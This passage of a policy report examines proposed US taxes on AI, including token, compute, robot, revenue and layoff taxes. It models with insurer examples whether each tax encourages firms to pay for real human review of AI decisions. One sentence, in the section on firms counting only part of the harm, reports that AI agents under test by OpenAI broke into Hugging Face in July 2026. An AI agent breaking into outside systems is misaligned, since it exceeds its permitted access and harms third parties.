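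| Sen. Sanders | One-time 50% tax on large AI companies, payable in stock | Introduced in June |
| Rep. Salinas | 1 cent per kilowatt-hour on data centers with more than 1 megawatt of capacity | Introduced in August |
| Sen. Warner | No immediate write-off for AI data centers | Introduced in July |
| Sen. Wyden | No immediate write-off for data centers, plus a tax on their operators' receipts | White paper in August, draft bill planned for the fall |
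| Sen. Kelly | Taxes on technology companies to pay for a fund for workers | Proposed in September |

Kelly's plan is the most recent. In May he said only that a tax was one possibility, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026). By late September he had proposed legislation, according to Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly's labor-focused 'AI Horizon Fund'* (2026). None of these proposals has become law, and any bill Congress has not passed by the end of its term in early January 2027 will lapse.

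Gates's August essay is much less specific about the taxes he proposes on tokens and robots. TechRepublic's *Bill Gates Says Some Jobs Should Be Off-Limits to AI* notes that it gives no detailed design. Gates told Axios that he had in mind the biggest change to the tax system in his lifetime, which sounds like far more than a 2 or 3 percent tax.

Ramzanali's October paper lists options without recommending any one of them. Its four automation taxes are a robot tax, equal taxation of labor and capital, a layoff tax, and a surcharge for displaced workers. Only equal taxation doesn't require the government to identify a robot or a lost job, because the government could achieve it by changing general tax rates.

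### Robots and other equipment

A robot tax would apply to the price of a machine, which the buyer already records in its accounts. But it is hard to decide which machines count as robots. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the think tank American Action Forum, asked in comments to Bloomberg Government, "What counts as one robot?"

Suppose a factory buys a $200,000 packing robot and the tax is 5 percent, or $10,000. The supplier could instead sell a $40,000 robot arm with $160,000 of conveyors, software and installation, which cuts the tax to $2,000. If the supplier builds the arm into a "packing machine" and the law exempts ordinary machinery, the factory owes no tax. The government could prevent this by taxing all machinery, but then it would also tax hospital scanners and other equipment that doesn't replace workers. The American evidence on write-offs suggests that this broader tax would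 also reduce factory employment.

In Transformer's *Why we need to think about taxing AI*, economist Spencer Bastani's main practical objection is that the same machine may replace workers in one factory and help them in another. The article also describes an idea from Oberson, one of the first academics to propose a robot tax. He would tax a robot's owner on the salary of the people it replaced, much as Swiss homeowners pay tax on the rent their home would fetch. A tax office can look up what similar homes rent for, but it would struggle to set a salary for a robot that does part of the work of three people, or for one in a new factory that never employed anyone.

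At a February 2026 roundtable hosted by KPMG, the accounting firm, participants doubted that anyone could define a robot or an AI system for tax purposes. They discussed proposals to tax firms on measures such as profit per employee instead. That would avoid the need for a definition, but the tax would also fall on a small, successful design studio that had never automated a job. A firm could also lower its bill by employing low-paid workers directly instead of contracting out their work.

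None of these equipment taxes would reach the insurer that settles claims with rented AI, because it buys no equipment.

### Lost deductions

The government could refuse a deduction through existing tax returns, where firms already list their equipment to claim it. The cost to firms depends on whether the government delays the deduction or abolishes it. In the earlier example, deducting a $260,000 robot immediately saves a firm $54,600 in tax. If the firm has to spread the deduction over five years and the interest rate is 5 percent, it loses about $5,000, which raises the robot's after-tax cost by 2.4 percent. If it can never deduct the robot, it loses the full $54,600, which raises the after-tax cost by 27 percent. Warner and Wyden want to end the immediate write-off for data centers, which by itself would only delay the deduction.

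According to the Tax Foundation, a 2025 law gave short-lived equipment the same tax treatment as wages, while most long-lived assets are still treated less favorably. Michel agrees in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas* and says the payroll tax is the only significant difference left. Losing a deduction could roughly offset that tax, but Michel doubts this is needed because he expects workers to bear the tax through lower pay.

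Firms that rent AI would escape this tax too. The government could refuse to let them deduct the rental fee, but it would have to decide which of a firm's software bills were for tools that had replaced a person. Firms that make no profit would lose little in the short run, because they have no tax bill to reduce. Leddy quotes the Tax Foundation's objection that neither senator's plan covers data centers outside the United States, so the plans may drive investment abroad.

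### Computing power

A government could base the tax on the chips a company buys, the calculations they perform or the electricity they use. All three are relatively easy to report. Irwin and colleagues note that large cloud companies already record how much computing their customers use and whether it trains a model or runs one. Electricity use is even easier to report because utilities meter it. Faivre and Cen (2026) report in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* that Virginia's lawmakers have approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to data centers' electricity use.

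Salinas expects her tax of 1 cent per kilowatt-hour to raise $1.76 billion a year, which implies taxing 176 billion kilowatt-hours. It would apply equally to a data center that settles insurance claims and one that stores a hospital's records. Limiting the tax to AI would be much harder. For example, Faivre and Cen ask whether electricity used to produce search results counts as AI-related, since searches indirectly produce data for training models.

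An American insurer could also use a model in an untaxed foreign data center and hardly notice the difference. ITIF's *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026) gives this and slower productivity growth as its two reasons for opposing the tax.

Better engineering also shrinks the tax. Irwin and colleagues imagine a model that writes the code for a website, and an improved version that writes the same code with half the computing. The programmer it replaces is no better off, but the tax falls by half. Gordon and Patel make a similar point about taxing the computing used to train models, and add that such a tax discourages the training that makes models better.

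### Tokens

Irwin and colleagues argue in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* that governments could track tokens more easily than automation because AI companies already count tokens for billing. Casar also makes the point about billing in The American Prospect. Irwin and colleagues rate the "auditability" of token, corporate, payroll and computing taxes as high, and that of a levy on automation or a lost deduction as low, but these ratings are judgments rather than measurements.

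A company that bills by the token would like a high count on its invoices and a low one on its tax return. Irwin and colleagues list several ways to get the low one. The company can divide the same text into tokens differently, secretly use a cheaper model than the customer paid for, or leave out the hidden tokens that a model produces while it reasons. They propose three stages of checks:

1. The cloud company that runs the model compares the reported tokens with its own records.
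2. If that fails, the government charges a standard amount based on the average use of that kind of model.
3. If that fails too, auditors get access to the model itself.

Irwin and colleagues concede that the technical problems in the first two stages are still unsolved. For now, the government would therefore need the third stage, which AI companies are likely to resist to protect their intellectual property. The first stage also assumes that the cloud company is independent of the model's owner. When one company owns both the model and the data center, Irwin and colleagues would apply the same duties to that company, so it would be checking itself.

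Irwin and colleagues may not need much of this machinery for their own tax, which is a percentage of the customer's bill. An auditor could check how much money the AI company received, as with any sales tax, without counting tokens. That makes the tax easier to enforce than they suggest, but only where one party sells AI to another and the invoice shows it.

#### Running the model in-house

An insurer that spends $1 million a year on tokens could avoid a token tax on business customers by downloading an open-weight model and running it on its own servers. Tax authorities would then have no sale, invoice or cloud company's records to check. Irwin and colleagues call this a core problem and suggest an international registry of advanced chips. A registry might show that the insurer owned the chips, but not whether it used them to settle claims or forecast floods.

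Servers and engineers cost money, so the move would save the insurer money only if the tax were large enough. A 3 percent tax would cost it $30,000 a year, which would not pay for one engineer. A tax that doubled the price of AI would cost it $1 million a year, which might well justify the move. The low rates in Casar's bill would therefore be fairly safe from this kind of avoidance, but they are also too low to save many jobs.

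Rep. Greg Casar's bill covers open-weight models. According to his office, a company that deploys such a model would pay the tax if it uses the model to reduce workforce costs. To collect from an insurer, for example, the government would have to show that the insurer had used AI to cut staff costs, and the insurer could reply that it had bought the system to answer customers faster. Taxing tokens was meant to avoid this kind of dispute.

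#### Buying AI abroad or inside other software

Irwin and colleagues propose collecting the tax where the customer is, so moving a data center abroad would not avoid it. This works if an insurer buys tokens directly, because the bill shows where the insurer is. But the insurer could buy claims software from a foreign company that buys tokens in its own country and charges a flat $300 a month, so the insurer's bill lists no tokens. The insurer's government would then have to tax the whole $300, including the part that pays for ordinary software, or rely on the foreign seller to say how much of the price was for AI.

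Irwin and colleagues' exemption for business customers avoids this problem but creates a smaller one, because self-employed people could buy a chatbot subscription through their business and use it at home. Irwin and colleagues would also exempt AI companies with revenue below a threshold, which gives customers a reason to buy from small sellers and gives large sellers a reason to split up.

#### Using fewer, costlier tokens

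Tom Steyer, as a candidate for governor of California, proposed taxing large AI companies a fraction of a cent for every unit of data they process. According to Bloomberg Government, he did not say what fraction. A fixed tax per token gives customers a reason to switch to models that use fewer tokens for the same job. Suppose the tax is $1 per million tokens. A weaker model needs a million tokens for a job and costs $1 before tax, while a stronger one needs 50,000 and also costs $1. The tax adds $1 to the first and 5 cents to the second, so customers switch to the stronger model and the government loses 95 percent of the revenue.

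The number of tokens in a sentence also depends on the language and on how a company's software divides text. With a fixed tax per token, people who write in some languages would pay more for the same work, and AI companies could reduce their tax by making each token longer. Irwin and colleagues propose separate rates for different languages, and they welcome the incentive to divide text more efficiently.

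A percentage tax prevents this way of avoiding the tax, because a company that halves its token count and doubles its price still owes the same amount. But it also undermines one of Irwin and colleagues' arguments for taxing tokens instead of computing. They say the tax on the code for a website would stay the same if the model became more efficient, because the number of tokens would not change. That is true only of a fixed tax per token. If competition led companies to pass the savings on to customers, the price would fall, and so would their percentage tax.

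#### Which uses the tax would hit

Gordon and Patel object that a token tax falls on productive and wasteful uses alike. It would raise the price of tokens whether they are used to replace a clerk, to help a nurse look up a drug, or to run a second AI system that checks an insurer's first. Pringle reports that Gates wants to protect uses such as making medicine and education cheaper. But the same general chatbot may draft a lesson plan and a redundancy letter within an hour, and only someone who read the conversations could tell which tokens were exempt.

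Tokens are easier to track than automation when a large company sells them openly. Most ways of avoiding the tax replace that sale with something else, and a government that tries to tax the replacement soon has to determine what the AI was used for, as it would under a tax on automation.

### AI revenue

A tax on AI revenue would use figures that the AI company reports in its accounts, which outside auditors already check. The calculation doesn't depend on the number of tokens or the efficiency of the model, but it is hard to decide which revenue comes from AI. If an office software package costs $30 a month and includes an AI assistant, the seller can say that the assistant accounts for $2. A developer could also sell cheaply to a sister company that charges customers the full price, though Casar's bill guards against this by counting certain transactions between related companies.

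A bank that builds its own model and replaces its own staff with it has no AI revenue to tax. The token calculation in Casar's bill could help here because it uses the market value of the tokens a company processes, whether or not anyone pays for them. But it would apply only if the bank counted as a developer of a large enough model.

Osmonbekov names OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as the targets of Sanders's tax. But according to Thomson Reuters' *Sanders calls for tax on systemically important AI activity payable in equity*, the bill covers any company with more than $200 million in receipts from AI, including data centers and advanced robotics. Crossing that threshold would raise what a company owes from nothing to half its stock, so most firms near it would try to stay below, for instance by selling off a division.

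A tax on revenue would not depend on how a company's products affect jobs. A company that sells an AI system for spotting tumors would pay the same rate as one that sells automated call centers, and companies would owe the tax even if they made a loss.

### Layoffs

A layoff tax comes closest to what supporters care about. Employers would report their layoffs and pay tax either on all of them or only on those where machines replaced workers. Taxing all layoffs is simple, since payroll records show who has left. But it would also tax a restaurant that laid off staff because it lost customers in a recession, and it would make firms more cautious about hiring people they might later have to lay off.

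Taxing only AI layoffs would require determining whether AI caused each layoff. Osmonbekov describes a separate bill, also from one of Casar's cosponsors, that would make large employers and federal agencies disclose AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor. Those records would be useful, but a tax would give employers a strong reason to blame something else. Even honest employers may not know whether AI was the cause. Participants at KPMG's roundtable thought that companies announcing AI layoffs were often acting on what they expected the technology to do later, not on work it had already taken over.

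An employer can also shrink without laying anyone off. Suppose an insurer has 500 claims handlers, 12 percent of them leave each year, and it stops replacing them. After five years it has 264 handlers and has paid no tax. The applicants it would have hired lose out. Gates, in *High tech leader demands restraints on AI*, an abridged version of his essay, observes that employment has fallen among young workers in the most exposed jobs but not among their older colleagues, as one would expect if firms were automating by hiring less. A layoff tax would encourage firms to do more of this, leaving fewer trainees to become experienced examiners.

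Outsourcing is even harder to tax. Suppose the insurer's telephone calls go to an outside call center with 200 employees. The insurer ends the contract and hires an AI company that has never employed a telephone agent. The call center lays off its staff, but only because it lost a customer, and neither the insurer nor the AI company has laid off anyone. A new insurer that used AI from the start would avoid the tax in the same way, and if it took customers from older insurers, their layoffs would look like ordinary business failure.

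The government could charge the insurer for its contractors' layoffs, but it would then have to track every canceled contract. A surcharge on firms with unusually few workers for their sales would apply to the new insurer, but it would have the same drawback as a tax on profit per employee.

### Which proposals mention oversight

According to PRIA's summary of Casar's bill, grants from the jobs program must go to jobs whose main duties are performed by a person. This is the provision in the summary closest to human oversight, but it protects human work, not the review of an AI system's decisions.

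Sanders's bill goes further on regulation. Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) criticizes the bill because it would create an entirely new regulatory regime. But the findings in the text from Sanders's office link safety to a public stake in AI companies. A government shareholder might influence how a company builds its models, but it would not review individual AI decisions, such as a refused loan. Gates imagines "a human in charge" who uses AI in fields such as education and mental health care, but he presents this as part of his plan for "Human Reserved" work and does not connect it to the tax.

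Faivre and Cen make the clearest link between a tax and oversight, because they want the revenue to pay for monitoring, auditing and expert staff at regulators. This would be government oversight of the industry, and an insurer's customers would still need someone at the insurer who could overturn a bad decision. Faivre and Cen add that tax bills can pass the US Senate with a simple majority, which many other AI rules cannot. They also think that harms to people's rights, such as discrimination, may be poor candidates for taxation.

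One detail of Casar's bill could even work against oversight. If the two insurers from the beginning both ran open-weight models on their own servers, the one that laid off most of its department but kept a small team of careful examiners would owe the tax, because it had reduced its workforce costs. The other, which kept all its staff clicking "approve", would owe nothing.

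## Why firms may buy too little human oversight

An insurer that lets AI settle its claims has some reason to check the results even without a law or tax requiring it, because mistakes can cost it money. It will add examiners as long as the errors the next one catches save it more than that examiner costs. This gives the best result overall only if the insurer pays for all the harm its mistakes do. If customers or outsiders bear part of the harm, the insurer will hire too few examiners.

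### Counting only part of the harm

Suppose the insurer's AI makes 500 serious mistakes a year, and each does $4,000 of harm. An examiner costs $110,000 a year and finds 40 percent of the mistakes that the other examiners miss. The table shows how much each additional examiner saves the insurer. The savings depend on the share of harm borne, which is the fraction of the damage from its AI's errors that a firm pays for.

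| Examiner | Extra mistakes caught | Saving if the insurer bears all the harm | Saving if it bears a quarter | Saving if it bears a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 200 | $800,000 | $200,000 | $80,000 |
| Second | 120 | $480,000 | $120,000 | $48,000 |
| Third | 72 | $288,000 | $72,000 | $29,000 |
| Fourth | 43 | $173,000 | $43,000 | $17,000 |
| Fifth | 26 | $104,000 | $26,000 | $10,000 |

An insurer that bears all the harm hires four examiners, who catch 435 of the 500 mistakes. One that bears a quarter of the harm hires two, and one that bears a tenth hires nobody, because even the first examiner would save it less than she costs. Hiring nobody instead of four examiners saves $440,000 in pay but allows $1.74 million of harm that they would have prevented.

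The share of the harm that a firm bears also depends on the kind of mistake. If the AI pays a claim that the policy doesn't cover, the insurer bears the whole loss. If the AI refuses a valid claim, the insurer keeps the money and loses only if the customer fights the decision or leaves. So it could make sense for the insurer to employ a large team to look for overpayments and hardly anyone to read refusals. Sometimes the harm falls on outsiders, as in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

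### Cheap to automate, expensive to verify

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that the problem will grow as AI gets cheaper. They compare the cost of automating a task with the cost of having a person verify the result. A firm automates when the AI costs less than a worker. It pays for verification only when that costs less than its verification budget, the most it will spend on checking the task.

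More computing power and more recorded knowledge push the cost of automating down. The cost of verifying depends on people:

cost of verifying = expert's wage × time until a mistake comes to light ÷ expert's experience

A programmer learns within seconds that a piece of code won't run, while an investor may wait ten years to learn whether a start-up was a good investment. An experienced expert can often recognize a bad decision before its results arrive, but experience also raises the expert's wage. If an examiner with twice the experience checks a claim in half the time but earns two and a half times as much per hour, each check costs 25 percent more.

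Multiplying the wage by the whole waiting time probably overstates the cost of a check. Catalini and colleagues justify this by saying that the expert is responsible for the outcome until it is known, but an insurer does not pay an examiner for the two years in which a customer might sue. The formula is more believable as a ranking, in which mistakes that take longer to surface cost more to guard against, than as a measure of the actual cost.

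Firms will automate many tasks that are cheap to automate and too expensive to verify, and nobody will check the results. Catalini and colleagues measure the resulting bad output like this:

X = (1 − τ) × (1 − s) × L

- L is the amount of work that AI does.
- s is the share of that work that people can affordably verify.
- τ is alignment, a number from 0 to 1 for how closely the AI's work matches what people intended.
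- X is the work that is both unverified and not what people intended.

Suppose AI settles 1,000 claims a day, examiners verify 600 of them, and 90 percent of the AI's decisions are what the insurer's policies intend. Then X is 0.1 × 0.4 × 1,000, or 40 unnoticed bad decisions a day. If the AI takes on 2,000 claims and the examiners still verify only 600, the verified share falls to 30 percent and X rises to 140. Doubling the AI's work produces three and a half times as many unnoticed bad decisions. These figures are optimistic, because the formula assumes that verified work contains no mistakes.

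The firm can change s by spending more on verification. Catalini and colleagues give the condition for its most profitable choice, where θ is the share of harm borne:

cost of a little more verification = θ × (1 − τ) × L × resulting rise in s

The right-hand side is the harm that the extra verification prevents, multiplied by θ, the share of harm the firm bears. A government that cared about everyone would set θ to 1. Suppose each further step of verification prevents the same amount of harm, and the cost of each step rises in proportion to the verification already done. A firm that bears a quarter of the harm then does a quarter of the verification that would be best. As θ approaches zero, so does spending on verification. Catalini and colleagues expect this where harm is diffuse or slow to appear, or where courts and regulators rarely act on it.

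Even a firm that paid for all its own mistakes might verify too little, since its checks produce tools, precedents and safety knowledge that other firms can use for free. Competition can make this worse when buyers cannot tell carefully checked work from unchecked work, because unchecked work is cheaper and drives out the rest. Murray reports the same worry about firms that rush AI into use to keep up with competitors in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs*.

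Catalini and colleagues only sketch this part of the argument and leave the full mathematics to a later version. Still, the conclusion that firms buy too little oversight is hard to dispute, because it requires only that firms ignore costs they do not pay. The size of the shortfall depends on θ, which must differ greatly between a hospital and a company that writes advertisements.

### Paying someone to stay alert

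Even a firm that bears all the harm can have trouble buying oversight. On every claim the AI gets right, an examiner who approves every AI decision produces the same result as one who reads every file. If the AI is nearly always right, the firm can hardly tell the two apart. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* explains that the pay needed to keep people vigilant therefore rises sharply as AI becomes more reliable. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon (2025), of the Wharton School, call this the human-AI contracting paradox.

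Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, set out a general version of the model. The AI makes a mistake with probability p. The reviewer decides how much effort to make, which the firm cannot see, and more effort makes her more likely to catch a mistake. The firm observes only whether the final decision is right. In a simple case, a careful check costs the reviewer effort worth c and finds every mistake, and the firm pays her R for each correct decision. Someone who approves everything is right with probability 1 − p, and someone who checks is always right. Checking therefore earns her an extra p × R on average, and she will do it only if:

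R ≥ c ÷ p

Suppose a careful check takes $2 worth of effort and a mistake does $4,000 of harm, all of which the insurer bears.

| AI's error rate | Pay needed per claim | Average harm that a check prevents |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $20 | $400 |
| 1% | $200 | $40 |
| 0.1% | $2,000 | $4 |

The insurer pays for review when the error rate is 10 percent but stops when the rate falls below about 2.2 percent. At 1 percent, it would have to pay $200 to prevent $40 of harm. Yet the check takes only $2 of effort, so it is worth doing even at an error rate of 0.1 percent. Nearly all of the $200 would be extra income for the reviewer rather than a loss to society, but the insurer counts it as a cost.

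Wharton lists three ways a firm might respond. It can limit or delay its use of better AI, rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) had already studied the trade-off behind the last option in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, where a firm weighs an AI's better decisions against the need to keep people motivated to learn about each case. There is some evidence that people pay less attention when the AI is better. Collins, in *Human-AI collaboration*, describes an experiment by Dell'Acqua with 181 recruiters, in which those with the better AI spent less time on each résumé and followed its recommendations blindly, while those with a worse AI stayed more alert.

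#### Ways around the paradox

Yin and colleagues prove that if pay depends only on whether decisions are right, the pay needed to keep a reviewer checking rises as errors become rarer. When the error rate falls from 10 to 0.1 percent, a flat payment per correct decision must rise a hundredfold. Under more complicated rules, with a reviewer who doesn't mind risk, the proven minimum only triples, though a firm might have to pay more than that.

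The insurer could also pay a reviewer only when she corrects a real mistake, rather than for accuracy. At an error rate of 0.1 percent, the reward would have to be $2,000, but the insurer would pay it on one claim in a thousand, an average of $2 a claim. The reviewer's income would depend on luck, however. With 5,000 claims a year she would expect five rewards, and in a bad year she might get two.

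Yin and colleagues propose planting mistakes instead. If the insurer inserts a known mistake into 5 percent of the files and pays the reviewer $40 for each one she catches, her average earnings from checking return to $2 a claim. This holds however reliable the AI is, as long as she can't recognize the planted files without checking them. Yin and colleagues test the idea with survey and protein data, but assume rather than measure how reviewers would respond to the bonus. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), which did study how people respond, reports that bonuses aimed at the cases where human judgment adds most improved decisions, but also increased mental effort and reduced the number of tasks people completed.

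So attention can remain affordable, but the insurer still needs a reason to pay for it. At an error rate of 0.1 percent, a $2 check prevents $4 of harm on average. An insurer that bears a quarter of the harm avoids only $1 of loss, so it will not pay $2 for the check, whatever payment scheme is available.

Reviewers also need practice, which gets scarcer as AI improves. In the model of *The Institutional Window* (2026), a reviewer's skill grows when she works through a case that the AI got wrong and fades when she leaves the work to the AI. To keep her skill from declining, she must work through at least this share of cases:

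minimum share = rate of fading ÷ (rate of learning × AI's error rate + rate of fading)

If people gain skill ten times as fast as they lose it, the recommended share of cases to handle without decisive help from the AI is 33 percent when the AI errs on a fifth of cases, 67 percent when it errs on a twentieth, and 91 percent when it errs on a hundredth. For radiologists, *The Institutional Window* estimates the share at more than nine cases in ten. The share is lower if people also learn from checking the AI's correct answers, but it still rises as the AI becomes more reliable unless they learn as much from correct answers as from wrong ones. A hospital that followed this advice would give up most of the time the AI saves.

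### When reviewers decide not to check

Employees also choose how carefully to check the AI's work, and they bear only part of their employer's loss from a mistake. Their effort can depend on how capable they think the AI is, and *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) studies what happens when they misjudge its ability. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task herself, hand it to AI and check the result, or hand it over without checking. She weighs her chance of success under each option against the effort it takes.

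In their example, the worker gains 8 points from a success and loses 6 from a failure, while her employer gains 14 or loses 12. She succeeds 75 percent of the time on her own, and the AI succeeds 65 percent of the time. If she is poor at spotting the AI's mistakes, checking its work is not worth her effort. Handing over the task then lowers her expected payoff by 1.4 points, a tenth of the 14-point gap between success and failure, but saves her the effort of doing it. She does the task herself if it takes 1.3 points of effort, but hands it over without checking if it takes 1.5, which leaves her employer worse off by more than 2 points.

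So a small difference between two workers can lead one to do all the work and the other to do none. Better AI can also make results worse. If the AI's success rate rises to 70 percent, a worker loses only 0.7 points by handing over the task. Workers for whom the task takes between 0.7 and 1.4 points of effort now hand it over too, and their success rate falls from 75 to 70 percent. In this model, people who are good at spotting mistakes do better with AI because checking is worth the effort for them.

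Huang and colleagues also show how to fit the model to real data, using one clinician's readings of 38 chest X-rays. The clinician was right on 17 cases when working alone and on 15 when using AI, while the AI alone was right on 14. Using the AI cut the clinician's time per case by about a third. The two-case difference could easily be chance, and Huang and colleagues present the exercise as an illustration rather than a test. They suggest that employers who can observe checking reward it directly, which leads more workers in the model to check.

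### Why firms may check enough anyway

Firms can bear a good deal of the harm they cause even if nobody sues. A firm known for bad decisions loses customers, at least if customers notice the mistakes. People notice when a parcel goes to the wrong address, but someone whose claim an AI wrongly refused may never find out. Contracts can also shift losses back to the firm that caused them. An insurer that buys claims software can require the supplier to pay for its errors, but a policyholder has little power to negotiate and an outsider has no contract.

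Insurance works in a similar way, because an insurer that covers firms against claims over their AI has a reason to demand good checks first. Catalini and colleagues expect AI companies to compete by guaranteeing results, which requires them to know how often their systems fail. But a firm buys such cover only for harm it would otherwise have to pay for, which depends largely on the law. Catalini and colleagues themselves expect firms to keep hiring expert reviewers in health care, finance and defense, where failure is expensive. Pinter also finds that firms do not always verify too little.

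The other objection is that software may do the checking better. Catalini and colleagues point out that some AI output, such as a mathematical proof, is much easier to check than to produce. The insurer in the earlier example bears a quarter of the harm and employs two examiners, who catch 320 of 500 mistakes. Suppose it buys a checking program for $10,000 a year that finds 60 percent of the mistakes, or 300. An examiner would then find 80 of the remaining 200, saving the insurer $80,000, which is less than she costs, so it dismisses both examiners. Another 20 mistakes get through, causing $80,000 of harm, but the insurer spends $210,000 less on checking, so society gains.

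This is a point in favor of automated checking. An insurer that bears only a tenth of the harm would benefit its customers even more, because it would go from employing no examiners to using the program. But human oversight is still too low. With the program in place, the insurer employs no examiners, even though three would each prevent more harm than they cost.

The program may also catch fewer mistakes than the insurer thinks. If the checker and the claims system use the same model, they may miss the same mistakes, which Catalini and colleagues call a false confidence trap. They assume that this overlap is large but do not measure it, and a checker from another company would probably miss fewer of the same mistakes. Suppose the insurer's program cannot detect half of the 500 mistakes and finds 60 percent of the others. It then catches 150 mistakes, not 300. One examiner would find 140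 of the remaining 350 and save the insurer $140,000, more than she costs. But an insurer that believes the program catches 300 would not hire her.

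## How each kind of tax changes the amount of oversight

An insurer that pays for only part of the harm its AI does will employ too few people to catch the mistakes. A tax can correct this only if the insurer owes less when someone checks the AI's decisions. A charge on unreviewed decisions and a tax credit for reviewers' pay both meet this condition, but token taxes and robot taxes don't, because the insurer owes the same whether or not anyone checks. However, the charge on unreviewed decisions also rewards firms for hiring people who review decisions only superficially, and the credit rewards them for giving other employees the title of reviewer.

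### A small claim with and without a reviewer

In an invented example, an insurer uses AI to settle small travel claims. The AI gets 2 percent of claims wrong, and each mistake does $100 of harm, so the average harm is $2 per claim. A reviewer paid $40 an hour spends 72 seconds on each claim, which costs $0.80, and catches 60 percent of the mistakes. She prevents $1.20 of harm per claim, so her work is worth more than it costs. But the insurer bears only 30 percent of the harm, so she would save it only $0.36 per claim, and it does not hire her.

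The insurer could also pay someone $0.30 per claim to glance at the file and approve it. This nominal reviewer has 27 seconds and catches 5 percent of the mistakes. The table gives the cost per claim of each choice, including the reviewer's pay and the remaining harm. The insurer's columns include only its own share of the harm, and they add any tax and subtract any credit. The table leaves out the price of the AI, $0.50 in tokens, because it is the same in every row.

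| | Cost to society | Insurer, no policy | Insurer, 10% token tax | Insurer, $0.44 charge per unreviewed claim | Insurer, 55% credit for reviewers' pay | Insurer, if it bears all the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | $2.00 | $0.60 | $0.65 | $1.04 | $0.60 | $2.00 |
| Nominal review | $2.20 | $0.87 | $0.92 | $0.87 | $0.71 | $2.20 |
| Real review | $1.60 | $1.04 | $1.09 | $1.04 | $0.60 | $1.60 |

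The insurer chooses the option with the lowest figure in its column. It would choose real review even without a tax if it bore more than two-thirds of the harm.

Real review isn't always worth its cost, though. If the AI's error rate fell to 1 percent, the reviewer would prevent only $0.60 of harm for $0.80. At these costs, review benefits society only when the AI errs on more than about 1.3 percent of claims. Above about 4.4 percent, the insurer would hire her without a tax or credit, because its 30 percent share of the harm she prevents would exceed her pay. A tax or credit can therefore help only between those two rates, and an AI system may pass through that range in a year or two.

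### Token taxes

A token tax of 10 percent adds five cents to every row of the table, so it gives the insurer no new reason to hire a reviewer. It can still change how many claims the AI settles.

Some claims are complicated and use more tokens. Suppose a clerk can settle any claim for $3 without mistakes. Using the AI costs the insurer the price of the tokens plus $0.60 for its share of the harm, so the insurer uses the AI for every claim that needs less than $2.40 of tokens. The tax lowers that limit to about $2.18, and claims that need between $2.18 and $2.40 of tokens go back to clerks. Customers gain because the AI would have done $2 of harm on each of those claims, but the gain doesn't come from oversight, since a clerk who settles a claim herself isn't overseeing an AI.

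By contrast, the typical claim, with $0.50 of tokens, costs society $3.00 with a clerk, $2.50 with the AI alone, and $2.10 with the AI and a real reviewer. No token tax would bring in the reviewer, and a tax of 380 percent or more would bring back the clerk, the most expensive of the three options.

The tax looks better if the number of examiners is fixed. In the earlier example based on the formula of Catalini and colleagues, examiners verify 600 of the 1,000 claims that an AI settles each day, and 40 bad decisions go unnoticed. If a tax reduced the AI's work to 900 claims and the insurer kept all its examiners, only 30 would go unnoticed. But an insurer that bears little of the harm has no particular reason to keep all its examiners when they have fewer claims to check.

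A token tax can also reduce checking. Suppose the insurer runs a second AI system that checks each claim for $0.10 and catches 40 percent of the mistakes. The checker prevents $0.80 of harm per claim and saves the insurer $0.24, so the insurer buys it. A tax above 140 percent raises the checker's price past $0.24, and the insurer drops it. The insurer doesn't hire a person instead, because she would still cost $0.80 and save it only $0.36. Society loses $0.70 on every claim. The rates in current bills are far below 140 percent, but a 5 percent tax would be enough to make the insurer drop a checker that cost $0.23.

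In this example the software checker also produces a larger net gain than the human reviewer, $0.70 per claim against $0.40. If the insurer already had the checker, the reviewer would find 60 percent of the mistakes it missed. That would be worth $0.72 per claim, slightly less than she costs, though she would cover her cost if each mistake did $120 of harm. The calculation also assumes that she is no worse at catching the mistakes the software misses than at catching others. Still, a government that wants fewer wrong decisions should be careful about taxing the cheapest way to find them.

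The tax may also lead the insurer to buy worse AI. Suppose a better model costs $1.00 per claim and errs 2 percent of the time, while a cheaper one costs $0.75 and errs 3 percent of the time. The cheaper model does an extra $1.00 of harm per claim, of which the insurer bears $0.30. It saves the insurer only $0.25, so the insurer stays with the better one. A 25 percent token tax raises the saving to about $0.31, and the insurer switches. Customers then lose an extra $0.70 per claim, and review still costs the insurer more than it saves, even at the higher error rate.

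Robot taxes also do not reward oversight. A factory pays the same tax on its welding robots whether or not an inspector can stop the line, and it may have to pay the tax on the camera that finds bad welds too.

### A charge on unreviewed decisions

Real review costs the insurer $0.80 per decision and saves it $0.36, a net loss of $0.44. A government could make review break even by charging the insurer $0.44 for each AI decision that no person reviewed.

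But the insurer can avoid the charge more cheaply by hiring the nominal reviewer. She costs $0.30, saves the $0.44 charge and prevents $0.03 of the insurer's own losses, which leaves the insurer $0.17 better off. Society loses $0.20, because she prevents only $0.10 of harm. The government collects nothing, and the insurer's records show that a person approved every claim.

A higher rate doesn't solve this. Whether the charge is $1 or $10, nominal review still costs the insurer $0.17 less than real review, because both avoid the charge in full. Better AI makes the problem worse. At an error rate of 1 percent, the $0.44 charge is too low to make real review worthwhile for the insurer but high enough to make nominal review worthwhile, so the charge produces only nominal review.

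Review can become nominal without anyone cheating. A manager who sets a target of 130 files an hour leaves about 28 seconds for each one, and even a conscientious reviewer will approve most of them. *When Thinking Pays Off* concludes that people tend to accept AI recommendations when their incentives don't reward checking, even when their own judgment would be better.

The government might try to define review more strictly. It could set a minimum time per file, but the reviewer could spend those 72 seconds not paying attention, or lack the authority to change anything. It could require firms to show that reviewers overturn some decisions, but then firms would have a reason to overturn correct ones. The bonuses in *When Thinking Pays Off* had a related side effect. They could make people rely less on the AI even when it was clearly better than they were.

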